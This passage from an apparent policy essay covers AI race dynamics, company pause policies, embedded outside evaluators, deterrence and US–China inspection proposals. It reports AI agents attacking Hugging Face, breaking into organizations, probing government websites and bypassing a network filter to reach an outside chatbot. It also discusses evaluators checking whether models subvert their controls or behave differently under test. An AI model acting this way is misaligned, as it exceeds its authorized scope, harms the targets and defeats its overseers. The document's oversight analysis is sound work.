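| A races | A: 2.5, B: −1.5 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Each side now does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. If the added risk lowered a side's payoff by more than 2, that side would do best to hold back whatever the other did. At 1.5, each side's choice depends on what it believes the other is doing, so a reliable way for each to check on the other could prevent the race.

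Barnett and Scher would ease the dilemma by separating the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI work and halt it on demand. They argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want this ability. To justify building it, governments need only evidence that a halt might someday be necessary. But Barnett and Scher also want governments to use it eventually, perhaps for decades, and they concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. Opponents can reasonably suspect that once the Off Switch exists, its supporters will press governments to use it.

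The American government has shown little interest. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. It also quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says this cannot wait until 2027.

### Two standards of proof in company policy

Companies can decide in advance where the burden of proof lies. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, although nobody had shown that the model had reached that level. The company treated its own uncertainty as a reason for restriction, which put the burden on showing that the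 model was safe.

Meeting that burden can take many test runs. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95 percent confidence that a model attacks outsiders in fewer than 1 percent of its runs on some task. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no attack in n runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent after about 300 runs. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs without an attack. Even those runs would prove little if the model could tell it was being tested.

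OpenAI's standard affected how the company handled Astra more than whether it released the model. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. But a company's lead does not affect how dangerous its model is. If two developers a month apart both adopted the condition, neither would have to pause, however strong the evidence of danger.

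The later pauses of 2026 mostly followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organizations, halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked that pause to the September 20 incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

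For each of these decisions, it was enough that a model had done something its developer had not authorized, so nobody had to establish what the model wanted. The drawback is that such decisions usually come after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The pauses also did not end the race to build more capable models. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so OpenAI was evidently still developing them.

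### Making attacks on AI projects less attractive

A government that restrains its own developers may still face a frightened rival. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts ways to discourage an attack on an AI project into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack look unlikely to succeed. A state can defend its data centers, hide them, harden them, or spread the work over so many sites that no single loss matters. The state must pay for most of this beforehand, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works poorly when attacks are cheap, because a hacker with a tiny chance of success may as well try. Mueller notes that denial can even extend to destroying a rival's means of attack in advance, which is itself a preventive strike.

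Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate. The United States and China already have the forces to do this, so it may cost them less than protecting everything. But a threat to damage only the attacker's AI projects may fail, since a state that is losing the race might sacrifice its weaker program to destroy a stronger one. Threats of heavier retaliation are hard to believe when the attack is small. A clear red line makes a threat more credible but also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. If the attack is covert, the victim may not know whom to punish.

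Reassurance makes peace more attractive than attacking. Mueller's examples include sharing technology, opening AI programs to outside view, and deliberately leaving data centers vulnerable. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative looked so bad. A government can later withdraw what it offered, just as it can reverse a signal of restraint, so Mueller would continue the benefits only while both sides behave well. He thinks reassurance is more promising with other countries than between Washington and Beijing, at least for now.

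The three approaches also interfere with one another. A state cannot fully protect its data centers and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and the forces it needs for retaliation may look like preparations for attack. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks to their source clearly desirable. It would also help with AI systems that act on their own, because a government that can trace an intrusion to a runaway agent is less likely to blame a rival state.

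Mueller adds that China might not want to attack. Its leaders could let American companies reach AGI first, copy what works, and try to put it to better use. They would then have more reason to spy on American projects than to sabotage them.

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, relies mainly on denial. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It has a great advantage here because it requires little knowledge of what a rival intends or when the rival will reach AGI.

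Rideout also has weaknesses. A rival may not be able to tell a system for countering its weapons from a system for attacking it. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller warns in an earlier chapter that they may resist giving up efficiency for resilience. The strategy also offers less protection against an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and the extra backups could help keep such a system running.

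### Inspecting data centers and chips

Several proposals would instead give governments better evidence, so that they had less need to guess.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly informs | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centers and chips | Proposals, with no US–China agreement | Capability, and roughly timing | The purpose of the work, and undeclared sites |
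| Embedded outside evaluators | Under way at Anthropic; first agreements signed at OpenAI | Capability, propensity and some timing at one developer | Government plans, and other developers |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, with important details unsettled | Intention and timing, once something has gone wrong | Whether the other side is telling the truth |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in September; the two leaders discussed AI in November | Declared intentions | Secret plans, and what later leaders will want |

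Inspectors could count chips and check whether a data center had stopped training a system. If it had, a worried government would know that the system was further from completion. To learn the system's purpose, inspectors would have to see the military and economic secrets that put AI in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control.

No such inspections are close to happening. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

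### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Companies have moved faster than governments. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss dangers that depend on a company's own monitoring and procedures.

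Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

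OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture behaviors such as deception. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

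Critics think these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

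Evaluators' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was alarming.

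Full access would not guarantee understanding either. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes them as admitting that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Embedded evaluators are still the most promising source of evidence about an AI system's propensity, since they can study it during training and internal use. They may also notice that AI is taking over the company's research, which would help with timing. But they cannot see a government's plans for the system, and Chinese officials may put little trust in evaluators chosen by an American company.

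### The US–China channel and dialogue

The two governments' arrangements are at an earlier stage. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts showing that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange in November.

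Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included that commitment. Even a signed promise would be hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what a computer recommended.

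The channel's value depends on details that the September announcement left open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises a harder problem in the same article. If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

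A phone call alone would do little to reduce suspicion. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States ordered an attack on its power grid, and an American official calls to deny it. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would do so perhaps 95 percent of the time, so China's estimate should fall only to about 49 percent. If the official also sends the agent's records, and an innocent government could produce convincing records 80 percent of the time while a guilty one could fake them 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 11 percent. The channel would therefore work best if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to send. American officials might hesitate to send records that could reveal how the company's system works.

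### Whether inspection helps an attacker

A government that admits inspectors may reveal targets and industrial secrets to its rival. Mueller accepts that openness tends to increase a rival's ability to attack.

Inspections and registers of data centers could help an attacker choose targets. The danger is smaller at the largest data centers, since satellites can already find them, but inspectors could still learn which power connection or cooling plant an attacker should hit. A register of smaller sites would reveal sites that a rival might never have discovered. States could start with known sites and keep inspectors away from critical equipment, but they would then learn nothing about hidden projects, which they fear most.

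Companies have faced a milder version of the problem with secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, which is also due to assess OpenAI. But a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. The conflict would be worse between rival states. A new training method might be both the best evidence that a breakthrough was near and the secret most worth stealing.

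Inspection could also make an attack more tempting by confirming a rival's capability without revealing its intentions. When Israel attacked Iran in 2025, inspectors had documented Iran's enriched uranium but had not settled what it was for. A state that opens its data centers to inspectors will therefore want a promise that nobody will strike them.

Since 1992 India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January, under an agreement not to attack them. The United States and China could make a similar agreement about data centers without revealing anything about the models inside. It would protect only the sites that each government chose to declare, and neither side would learn what the other meant to do with its AI.
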